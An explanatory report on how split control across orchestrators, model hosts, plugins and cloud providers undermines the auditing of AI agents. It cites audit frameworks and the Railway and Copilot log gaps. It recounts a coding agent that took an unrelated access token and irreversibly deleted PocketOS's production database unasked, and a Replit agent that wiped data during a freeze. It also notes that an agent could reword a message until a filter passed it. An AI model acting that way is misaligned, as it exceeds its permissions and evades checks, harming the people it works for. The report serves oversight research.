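# Control fragmentation in composed AI systems and its effect on auditability

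## What a composed AI system is and what an auditor needs from it

A composed AI system combines one or more AI models with orchestration software, tools, plugins, data stores and outside services. A language model on its own only turns text into text. The software around it lets it search a database or send a message. An orchestrator (a program, or a model directing one) breaks a task into steps and passes them along. The model answers each step with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request for software outside the model to read, write, send or run something. A model that works in a loop like this, choosing its next action based on the last result, is an agent. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a single application may contain a planner, specialised agents, model endpoints, retrieval systems, durable memory, tool adapters, human approval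 points, identity services and policy engines.

Different organisations often run these components, and each component has its own permissions and records. The result is control fragmentation, which means that the power to permit, stop and record actions is split among several components or operators, none of which covers the whole action. Anyone who later has to work out what the system did, and whether it was allowed to, starts with evidence held in several places, which several parties chose to keep for their own reasons.

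### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of a furniture company asks the office assistant to email a customer about a late delivery. The company bought the assistant from a software firm, whose product is the orchestrator. A second firm hosts the model and a third hosts the customer database. A small developer wrote the mail plugin, which hands messages to a commercial mail service. Real arrangements vary, but a common one looks like this:

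| Step | Who decides | Who permits | Who executes | Who records | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee types the request | Employee | Company's login system | Assistant app | App's conversation log | Employee |
| Orchestrator sends the request to the model | Orchestrator's code, under the company's settings | Model host, by checking an access key | Model host's servers | Model host; the orchestrator if someone switched logging on | Orchestrator or model host |
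| Model asks for the customer's record | Model | Database, by checking the orchestrator's credential | Database tool | Database query log, under the orchestrator's account name | Orchestrator or database |
| Model drafts the email and asks to send it | Model | Mail service, by checking the plugin's access token; a human approver if the company set one up | Mail plugin and mail service | Mail service: sender, recipient, time | Orchestrator, plugin or approver, until the message leaves |

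The component that chooses an action is rarely the one that authorizes it. The model picks the record and writes the email but has no credential of its own. The database checks the orchestrator's credential, which probably gives access to every customer's file, so the employee's narrower rights may never be checked. Security researchers call the general hazard the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The mail service confirms that the token is valid but cannot determine whether the employee wanted to send this text.

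If the model pulls the whole record, including a note about the customer's credit history, and puts the note in the email, every check in the table still passes. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar case in *Auditable Agents*. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for a human operator, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. They claim that most deployed agent systems leave the operator unable to say with confidence what happened, whether it broke policy and who was responsible. Their evidence for this is only indirect. They rely on a scan of six open-source agent projects and treat its 617 security findings as a proxy for weak audit evidence. They did not examine any commercial deployments.

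Nobody in the furniture company's chain built a faulty part. Sharma and Shah make the same point about agent software in general, writing that fragmentation is "not a defect in any individual component" and comes from components that evolved independently. Their paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiments, so it is more useful as a description of the problem than as evidence for a solution. In one of their examples, a request as harmless as "investigate the failed deployment" can lead to file reads, new processes, network connections, use of credentials and configuration changes. The components approve the file reads for a person who approved only the request itself.

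### Four kinds of gap

Four working labels help to compare cases in which control fragments. They do not come from the research literature as a set.

A permission gap is an action that each component's own rule allows but the person in charge never authorised, such as the credit note in the email. A recording gap is an action, or a needed fact about it, that no component writes down, such as the approver's consent if it was given over the phone. A linking gap occurs when the records exist but nobody can join them into one account. For example, the database log has a query number and the mail service has a message number, but the only connection between the two events is that they occurred eleven seconds apart. An ownership gap is a check or response that each operator thinks is another's job. For example, the plugin's developer assumes that the orchestrator screens outgoing text for personal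 data, the software firm assumes that the company has configured this screening, and the company assumes that it was included in the product it bought.

A system can have either control or auditability without the other. It might log every step of the leaked credit note perfectly, which makes the auditor's work easy but doesn't help the customer. It might also refuse every improper action and keep no record of the refusals.

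Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, give reason to think the ownership gap has more to do with how engineers divide work than with carelessness. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects, and asked how they handled the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Participants readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always said that dealing with them was a job for someone else in the chain. One engineer, who assembled translation demos from existing components, declined full responsibility for the framework he used because it was an open-source project, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and put final responsibility on whichever client deployed the service. A technical lead at a virtual-reality firm was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. Widder and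 Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of splitting software into self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand the inside of anyone else's. Modularity is good engineering practice, but engineers who work this way also learn not to look beyond their own part.

The sample came partly from the researchers' own contacts. The interviews predate today's agents, cover social harms in general, and contain little about logging. They therefore show one way ownership gaps arise, but not how often this happens.

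### What an audit has to deliver

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and a company reaches it when an auditor can find out whether the system broke any policy and, if so, who has to answer for it. Auditability is a property of the system, which is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors can therefore fail if the system was not auditable when it ran, because auditing cannot add that property afterwards.

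Legal scholars often require more of accountability than an accurate reconstruction of events. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat it as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. On that view, even a flawless reconstruction is not enough if nobody has the power to act on it. The narrower definition, which requires only the reconstruction, suits the question of evidence.

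According to Nian and colleagues, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from tampering. Each part needs its own condition.

To fill s, the auditor needs recoverable actions. Nian and colleagues measure this with coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct a logged action that the log preserves. Suppose the furniture company's run contained four relevant actions: a database query, a first attempt to send that a filter blocked, a human approval, and a second, successful attempt. The log holds the query and the successful send, so coverage is 2/4. Reconstructing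 the query takes four fields (caller, time, arguments, returned data), and the log has two. Reconstructing the send also takes four (sender, recipient, time, text), and the log has three. Average fidelity is then (0.50 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63. A log that contained only the words "tool called" for each of the four actions would score 1 on coverage but close to 0 on fidelity.

To fill the context slot, an auditor needs records of the whole run, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. In the example, the auditor can find a query and an email but not the blocked attempt between them. The same two entries would appear whether the filter blocked nothing or the agent reworded its message until it passed. Nian and colleagues again pair two measures, the fraction of phases observed and the amount of activity in the phases missed, because the phase missing from a log that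 captures nine out of ten could contain one step or a thousand.

Checkable policy, the condition for ν, means that the record contains enough information to determine compliance mechanically. Attributable responsibility, the condition for r, means that the record traces the delegation chain from the component that acted back to the person who gave the task. Such a chain might lead from a mail plugin to an orchestrator to an employee, and the main measure credits only complete chains. If one agent hands a task to another, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service, a log that names only the second agent doesn't show who gave the task or which component finally acted.

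The last condition is trustworthy evidence. Nian and colleagues grade it in levels, starting at level 0, where anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. Above that are append-only logs, then logs whose entries are cryptographically linked. At level 3, digital signatures let a third party verify the record without relying on the original system. Signing a log after an incident protects it from then on but doesn't show whether anyone altered it earlier. The other four conditions depend on this one, because a complete and detailed log that someone has edited is worse than an incomplete but unaltered one.

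A run counts as auditable relative to a given set of policies and a set of minimum scores, so the same log can be good enough for one rule and useless for another. Nian and colleagues do not say how high the minimum scores should be, and they argue informally, but do not prove, that the five conditions are complete. The framework also covers only what they call structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. The rule that the customer in the example cares about (do not reveal private information about me) is not structural. A company would have to find a structural substitute, for instance that no outside message may follow access to credit data unless a redaction step comes in between. The audit could then check the customer's rule only as well as the substitute captures it.

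### When the log cannot answer

In this framework, checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: complied, violated, and undecidable. Let F be the set of fields that the rule requires, and let R be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the log about the steps that bear on the rule. The rule is decidable only if F ⊆ R. If even one required field is missing from all the relevant entries, the result is undecidable.

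To apply the rule "outside email needs prior approval", an auditor needs to know that the action was an email, that the recipient was outside the company, when it was sent, and whether somebody had approved it by then. The furniture company's log records the first three facts exactly but has no approval field. If the plugin sent a message at 10:05, the log would be the same whether a manager had approved it at 10:02 or nobody had approved it, so no analysis of the log can show whether the email complied with the rule. More entries of the same kind would not help, because they would lack the same field.

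Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from how they define decidability, and the hard part is listing the required fields correctly. The result is still a problem for anyone who judges a log by its size. If four of a company's ten structural rules depend on approval and the log does not record it, at most six are decidable. To raise that number, the company has to change what the log records before the next incident. Later analysis can sometimes infer who wrote a text from its style, but it cannot restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace.

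The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An approval field on one email doesn't show whether the next one was approved. If the software reliably fills in the field, an entry with "approval: none" is evidence of a violation, but an entry without the field isn't evidence either way. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity when a phase of a run is missing from the log, since the phase may never have happened or no component may have logged it. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

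In a composed system, the approval may well exist in another vendor's records, for example if the manager clicked "yes" in that vendor's chat application. If the auditor can obtain that record and match it to this email, they can decide whether the rule was followed. If the chat log contains only a "yes" at 10:02 and the manager approved six things that morning, the auditor still can't decide, this time because nothing links the "yes" to the email (a linking gap).

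### Why sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole

Certifying each component separately does not guarantee that the company's whole system is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a formal counterexample. Its model consists of capabilities and rules for combining them, including conjunctive rules, under which a new capability becomes reachable only when two others are present together. For example, if one agent can only read customer records and another can only send outside email, neither can leak a record alone, but the two together can. The proof needs just three capabilities and one conjunctive rule, and a diagram that only links capabilities in pairs cannot represent the problem. The paper presents its counterexample as deliberately minimal and does not establish how often real systems fail this way.

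*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes much further, arguing that a system's safety depends mainly on how its models are connected, more than on the models' own properties. An auditor needs only the weaker claim that the connections matter and that component tests leave them out, which ordinary engineering already supports. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees may not hold once systems are composed, and that different evaluators may have tested the components against different threats.

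*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example involving a workplace chatbot. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and a model then writes a crisis response, so a moment of stress ends in a formal report. The usual audits would struggle with this case because testing the model alone would show a reasonable answer to the crisis plan it received, while testing the finished application would reveal the overreaction but not its cause.

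### Why each supplier sees only part of the chain

Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tooling, and find that they lack the modularity of conventional supply chains. An actor in the chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, and little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The model host does not know that its customer's customer sells furniture, nor does the furniture company know how the host tested the model. Typically, no single actor controls the whole chain. The chain may also differ from one run to the next, because the output of one service can determine which service comes next, so its full shape may be apparent only afterwards.

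System prompts are standing instructions that operators place ahead of the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of these prompts, points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one. Two organisations' instructions may therefore conflict without either being able to find out.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the firm that ultimately uses the system. Suppliers may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, and so first appear when the system is in use. Better disclosure rules would help with confidentiality but not with risks that arise from interaction.

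Cobbe and colleagues observe that an actor may not know what information to retain, or in what form, if it does not know to whom it may later have to account. The developer of the mail plugin could not have known that a furniture company would adopt a rule about prior approval, so the plugin's log has no field for recording approval. Because the rule lay beyond the developer's accountability horizon at design time, an auditor cannot determine whether it was followed.

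It is hard to say how far this picture holds across the industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations, and much of the argument rests on conceptual analysis and a modest number of interviews. The dispersion is also uneven. Cobbe and colleagues stress that Amazon, Microsoft and Google appear at several points in many chains. A provider in that position could in principle join up more records than anyone else, though it may have little commercial reason to do so.

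### Interfaces as places to make records

Composition can also make auditing easier. A single program that took the request and sent the email would have only one operator, but it might keep no record of the steps in between. A composed system has to pass messages across its interfaces, and a tool call is easy to log because it has a name, explicit arguments and a definite moment before it takes effect. Software placed at that boundary can record the call, check it against a rule and hold it for approval, which would have supplied the furniture company's missing field. Nian and colleagues regard this as one of the main ways to make auditable agents technically feasible, and report a working example with small delays. Neumann and Singh want research on tracking data at the points where components interact.

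Separate operators also give the auditor independent records to compare. If the company secretly edits its orchestrator's log, the mail service still has its own entry for the message, on machines the company does not control. When a single operator keeps the only log, the auditor has nothing to check it against.

The boundary record is incomplete. It covers only calls that pass through the boundary, so it misses any network connection that a plugin opens on its own. In Nian and colleagues' example, the record captures which component made the call and which session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint verdict without any one party holding the complete record.

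## The PocketOS deletion: permissions split among four parties

PocketOS is a small American company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers relied on, with a single request to the company's hosting provider. The agent held a valid credential, and the provider's software worked as designed. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, so this was a permission gap.

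Four companies split control over the agent. PocketOS gave it the task, and Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, ran it. Anthropic supplied the model that chose each step, Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. Nearly everything known about the agent's side of the incident comes from a long X post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Railway responded on its company blog. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), a report on the recovery, found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

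### The deletion and the recovery

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. To do this, it needed an access token, which works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a one-line web request that called Railway's "volumeDelete" operation. The volume held the production data, and its backups disappeared too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Neither he nor Railway explains how the agent got the ID of a production volume during a staging task.

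The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane's post, dated 25 April in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), also places the deletion on the previous afternoon. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

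PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it.

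### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | Rule it applied | What it could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task, the project's written rules for the agent, the token and where it was kept | Written instructions to the agent | Its own files and the agent's session, but not, Crane says, how far the token reached |
| Cursor | The software that ran the agent's commands, and its standing instructions to the model | Its guardrails and approval settings | Commands and their output, but not what the volume held |
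| Anthropic | The model's training | The behaviour it had trained into the model | The text that reached the model, but nothing inside Railway |
| Railway | Tokens, programming interface, volumes, backups | A valid token of sufficient scope may delete | The token, the volume and its environment, but not the task |

The entries for Cursor and Anthropic are based on how coding agents generally work. Cursor's settings are the largest unknown. Crane quotes Cursor's advertising for "Destructive Guardrails" and for a mode that limits an agent to reading until a person approves its plan, but he does not say which of these PocketOS had switched on.

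Railway's part is better documented. The token had account-wide scope, which Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* as the maximum possible, covering everything in the account across every workspace. He also explains that the programming interface (API) has always run the operation that an authenticated client calls. Deployment scripts depend on that. The agent sent a valid token, so the API responded as it would have to a script.

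A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API was immediate, even though Railway's *Public API* describes the API as the same one that powers the dashboard. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently from Railway staff, explains that the dashboard used a path with a grace period, while the operation that the agent called had none. Anyone who tested deletion in the dashboard would have correctly concluded that it was reversible there, but would have learned nothing about deletion through the API.

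Railway knew about the difference before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same operation and asked for the production data back. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Yet when Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

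### Where Crane and Railway differ

Railway ties each project token to one environment, and a copy of its *Public API Reference* from before the incident already listed project tokens alongside the broader kinds. Crane's claim that Railway cannot limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so that every token is "effectively root" (all-powerful), is therefore too strong. Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed but that the easiest option was a token with more access than the work required. A customer had made a similar complaint before the incident in the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, finding it slightly unintuitive that leaving the workspace field blank produces an account-wide token.

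But Crane has a point about operations. Railway's narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and its documentation describes no token that can only manage domains. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its live service, as seems likely, the narrowest suitable token would have been one for the production environment, and that token might well have allowed the same deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab are partly talking about different backups. Crane says Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they could not survive its deletion. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups, and Railway had published the same warning well before April 2026. An earlier customer, tlonny, had asked for protection against this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer,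 and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports his claim that another copy existed. But that copy was little use to a customer who could not see it, and for more than a day Railway could not confirm that it could restore the data.

They also divide the blame differently. Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were architectural and exposed every customer with production data on the platform. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the token page was confusing and the delay was missing, but he also calls the operation a "legacy endpoint" and says the agent skipped protections that Railway had already built. The word "legacy" is too generous, because a Railway employee had just explained the operation's behaviour to a customer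 by quoting the current documentation. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported criticism of Crane too, and one reader commenting at Tom's Hardware thought a company was responsible for its own backups. The dispute reflects an ownership gap, in which each of these parties could name a safeguard that somebody else should have provided.

### What an auditor could learn from each log

Suppose PocketOS had a rule that nobody may delete production data unless a person has requested the deletion. To apply the rule, an auditor needs to know what the action was, which environment it affected, when it happened, and whether a person had requested it.

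Railway's *Audit Logs* lists the recorded fields, which include the event type, time, project, environment, details of the change and actor. Railway's entry for the deletion could therefore supply the first three facts. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated system, and there is no category for an agent. The entry would probably name the person whose account the token belonged to. An auditor with no other evidence would conclude that an employee had deleted the company's database, whether by mistake or out of malice. The log's "context" field might identify the token, but Railway does not document what the field contains.

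Cursor's record of the session would normally contain the user's request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the replies. An auditor could see that the request concerned staging and that nobody had mentioned deletion. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an auditor who had only this record might conclude that the agent had deleted a test volume. The record also would not show everything the token allowed or what happened to the backups.

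The two records would have been fairly easy to join. The volume's ID appears in the command Crane published, and Railway's entry should contain it too. PocketOS could obtain both records, so the linking gap was small, at least while the records lasted. Railway keeps audit entries for 18 months on its enterprise plan, 30 days on its professional plan, and only 48 hours on its cheapest plans, so a small firm on one of those would find no entry if it discovered a deletion three days later.

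### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of the press coverage led with it.

A language model answers such a question, like any other, by producing a likely continuation of the text it has been given. That text now included the project's rules, the deletion command and a question from the person who had lost the data. An apology listing broken rules is a likely continuation whether or not those rules influenced the earlier choice. The explanation therefore may not draw on the computation that produced the command.

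Parts of the answer are still useful because an auditor can check them elsewhere. The session would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But no log entry can confirm the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, because that claim describes what the agent believed when it acted.

The confession also does not reliably show that the agent broke a rule. The one system rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, such as a forced overwrite of a code repository, unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. The agent argued that deleting a volume is worse than anything the rule mentions, which is sensible but extends the rule. Cyber Security News omitted the word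 "git" when it retold the story and described the rule as a ban on all destructive commands without approval.

An earlier case shows the same temptation. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". Investigators may well be able to confirm the empty queries from a log, but not the panic.

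Anything the agent wrote before the call, such as a plan, would be better evidence because hindsight could not have shaped it. To establish a cause, an investigator would have to rerun the task many times with one thing changed, for example with the rule or the token removed, and compare how often the agent deletes the volume.

### Was this ordinary bad credential handling?

Much of what went wrong at PocketOS was not specific to AI agents. PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file, which security engineers warned against long before coding agents existed. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April reported personally choosing the wrong one and did not mention an agent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the changelog entry announcing the repair, names "a runaway script or an overeager agent" as equal dangers.

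The agent did make the token more likely to do harm. A script for managing domains uses its token only for domains, because that is all its author programmed it to do. PocketOS was in effect relying on the token's purpose to limit its use, but that purpose existed only in the minds of the people who had created it. To an agent looking for a way past an obstacle, the token was a credential that worked. Security engineers already assume that an intruder would treat it that way, but intruders are rare, and PocketOS had deliberately let this agent read the files on the machine.

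The other difference is who made the decision. The customer on 13 April meant to delete a volume but picked the wrong one. At PocketOS, no person decided to delete anything, so nobody had an occasion to check the name. Abdelwahab similarly observes that a human running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

### One change at each party

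PocketOS could have prevented this deletion by keeping the token off any machine where the agent could read files. A separate backup would have limited the damage but not prevented the deletion.

Cursor could have held the command until a person approved it, either in the tool itself or through a central check on tool calls. That would have worked only if the person understood the request, which showed a volume ID rather than the words "production database". A developer who had approved twenty harmless commands that afternoon might have approved this one too.

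Anthropic had no comparable switch. Better training could make a model more likely to stop and ask when its credentials fail, and doing so would have prevented this deletion. But the model had no independent way to tell which environment the volume belonged to.

Railway was best placed to intervene, because its software handled the token, the volume and the environment together. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message. That requirement would have stopped this deletion, as would a token that could only change domains. Standards for delegated tokens address that kind of limit. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. With these changes, the agent's request would still have succeeded, but PocketOS could have reversed the deletion if somebody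 had noticed in time.

Railway also promised to make token scopes clearer, and it now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It encourages them to use access that a user grants in the browser, which can be limited to viewing. Ordinary API tokens apparently still had no such option in August 2026, when a customer worried about agents deleting production data asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The pinned answer was that Railway had none, and it recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive.

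## Microsoft 365 Copilot: actions missing from the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office suite, answers questions using the emails, chats and files that the user has permission to open. Microsoft keeps an audit log so that a customer's security staff can check what Copilot read. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could use a file's contents in an answer without the file appearing in the log.

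Railway's log probably recorded the deletion in the PocketOS case, even if under the wrong party's name, but Copilot's log lacked the one fact an auditor would have wanted. The Copilot case is therefore a recording gap. Microsoft ran the assistant, the file store and the log, so the case shows that one operator can run every component and still have no complete record of an action. The customer also had no other company's log to compare with Microsoft's.

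### From report to fix

Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he was generating log entries to test a product feature when he noticed by accident that they were unreliable. He found the fault on 4 July and reported it at once to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports. On 10 July, while MSRC still listed his report as "reproducing", he saw that Copilot's behaviour had already changed. MSRC told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

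The fault may have been at least a year old. The German technology outlet heise reported in *AI assistant* that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Accounts differ on what the log contained when the fault occurred. Korman calls the log empty, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* refers to access without a log entry. But heise describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the last two are right, the gap was harder to notice, because an entry without a file name looks like the entry for a question that needed no file. For example, a company might allow only its personnel department to read salary files. An auditor who searched the log for those files would find no improper access and might report that everyone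 had complied, although the log could not show whether they had.

The fault let people read files without leaving the usual record, but only files they already had legitimate access to. Korman's example is an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, found no description of a specific harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because the fault removed the evidence that would normally reveal one. Korman thinks most organisations that used Copilot probably have incomplete logs, since he ran into the fault by chance. However, he had only his own tests and could not measure how often it happened elsewhere.

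Office 365 for IT Pros tried one request after the fix, and the resulting entry did list the files that Copilot had reviewed.

### Three places to write the log

Korman's account includes no technical explanation from Microsoft. The behaviour would make sense if the software took its list of files from the finished answer rather than from the search that preceded it. In an assistant of this kind, a retrieval component searches for relevant files and passes extracts to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The assistant then presents the answer, usually with references. A log based on those references will miss any file that contributed to the answer but wasn't cited, even though the user has learned what the file contains.

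A designer could also write the log at the retrieval component, or at the store where the files are kept. Each place gives an auditor something different:

| Where the log is written | Which file? | For which user? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Only the files that the assistant reports | Yes, if the user has signed in | Best evidence, if the log leads to the user's question |
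| Retrieval service | Every file whose text it passed to the model, used or not | Only if the assistant passes on the user's identity | The search terms at most |
| File store | Every file it served, but not text read from a separate index | The user or the assistant's own account, depending on whose credential the request carried | No |

Of the three, only the assistant receives the user's full question. Even the question gives limited evidence of the user's purpose, because an employee who asks for a summary of a customer list may want to use it in a sales meeting or give it to a rival firm.

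The retrieval service is the best place to establish which files reached the model, because it records them before the model writes its answer, so the answer's wording cannot alter the record. But if a search returns twenty files and the answer draws on one, the log lists all twenty, and an auditor cannot tell from it which one the answer used. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that such records could create legal costs, since an opponent in a lawsuit might demand every file that Copilot consulted. Customers also cannot always get this level of detail. In a June 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum, the moderator Sayali-MSFT (2026) wrote that the standard telemetry for agents built with Copilot Studio does not expose intermediate searches or discarded sources.

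A log at the file store has the advantage of not depending on the assistant. But many retrieval systems search an index, which is a copy of the text made in advance, so the store may not serve any file when the user asks a question. Korman also notes that Microsoft's log records a file read through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access. He considers this correct because the user did not open the file directly. However, when the Copilot entry omits the file, an auditor cannot count on finding an ordinary access entry for it.

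Assistants from other companies have to request files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file store. In a white paper warning customers about these rivals, Microsoft says they fetch the files through its programming interfaces on behalf of the signed-in user. SharePoint could record each request, regardless of what the outside assistant logged.

The most useful arrangement would combine the retrieval service's list of files with the assistant's record of the question. An auditor could match the two only if both included the same request identifier.

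### Old entries stay incomplete

The August 2025 fix applied only to new entries in Copilot's log. It could not add file names to earlier ones, and heise concluded that some past accesses to customers' files might be impossible to trace.

Office 365 for IT Pros points to two other sources an investigator could have used, compliance records of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes and a programming interface that returns a user's history with the assistant. An investigator could compare the text of an old answer with the files it might have come from. That could work for a single suspect but would be slow for a whole company, and it is possible only if the text has survived. Korman could not recover a screenshot of his accidental discovery, because Copilot had cut the conversation short in its history. The mailbox records that Office 365 for IT Pros examined after the fix listed the files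 consulted, but the list appeared to be new, so older records probably lack it.

Audit log entries also expire. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives the retention period as up to 180 days, or up to 365 days with Microsoft's E5 licence. Unless the customer had exported it, an entry from 17 August 2025 would have disappeared by mid-February 2026 under the shorter period, and by August 2026 under the longer one. Customers who first hear about the fault now can probably no longer save the surrounding evidence, as they could have in August 2025.

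### The dispute over telling customers

Korman asked MSRC when it would issue a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MSRC replied that it issues them when customers have to act to stay protected, and that Microsoft would apply this fix automatically. When he objected that this was not Microsoft's policy, MSRC said it had classified the fault as "important" rather than "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE number. He had not known that the fault had been classified. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault. He published his account a few days later.

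MSRC's first reason was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's pledge a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers have to act (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025). The second reason fits the pledge, as Korman concedes, because the pledge covers only critical vulnerabilities.

The CVE programme's rules are broader. Under these rules, as quoted by Microsoft (2024), a company like Microsoft should disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or a risk assessment by anyone else. Microsoft itself drew attention to the "or". Korman argues that customers did need to make a risk assessment, and he seems right. A hospital that had relied on the log to show who read patient files, for example, would have had to decide whether it could still trust that evidence. But the word "should" means that the rules recommend disclosure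 and do not require it.

The severity rating was also a poor basis for the decision. It indicates how much damage a vulnerability could do, and an automatic fix prevents most of that damage. But when a log has been faulty, customers also need to know which of their existing records they can trust. Korman asks about companies that use Microsoft's log to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health data. Those companies are responsible for their records, but only Microsoft knew that the records might be wrong. Better logging by the customer would not close this ownership gap.

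Customers needed the dates of the fault, the kinds of interaction affected and a list of other records that might help, as well as a CVE number. Microsoft had sent a roughly similar notice in February 2024, presented as a product update. It told customers that the field for accessed files had been empty in Copilot's audit records for meetings and would start to include a link to the recording in March. Microsoft therefore had a way to tell customers about a gap in this field eighteen months before Korman's report was resolved.

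### Changes to agents that left no entry

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. An auditor needs to know who changed an agent's settings and what the agent read. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that some settings changes produced no audit log entry, even though Microsoft documented them as logged.

The researchers created a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours. The log showed that someone had created the agent and had called a programming interface, and little else. Four kinds of change were missing:

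- changes to how users must sign in to the agent
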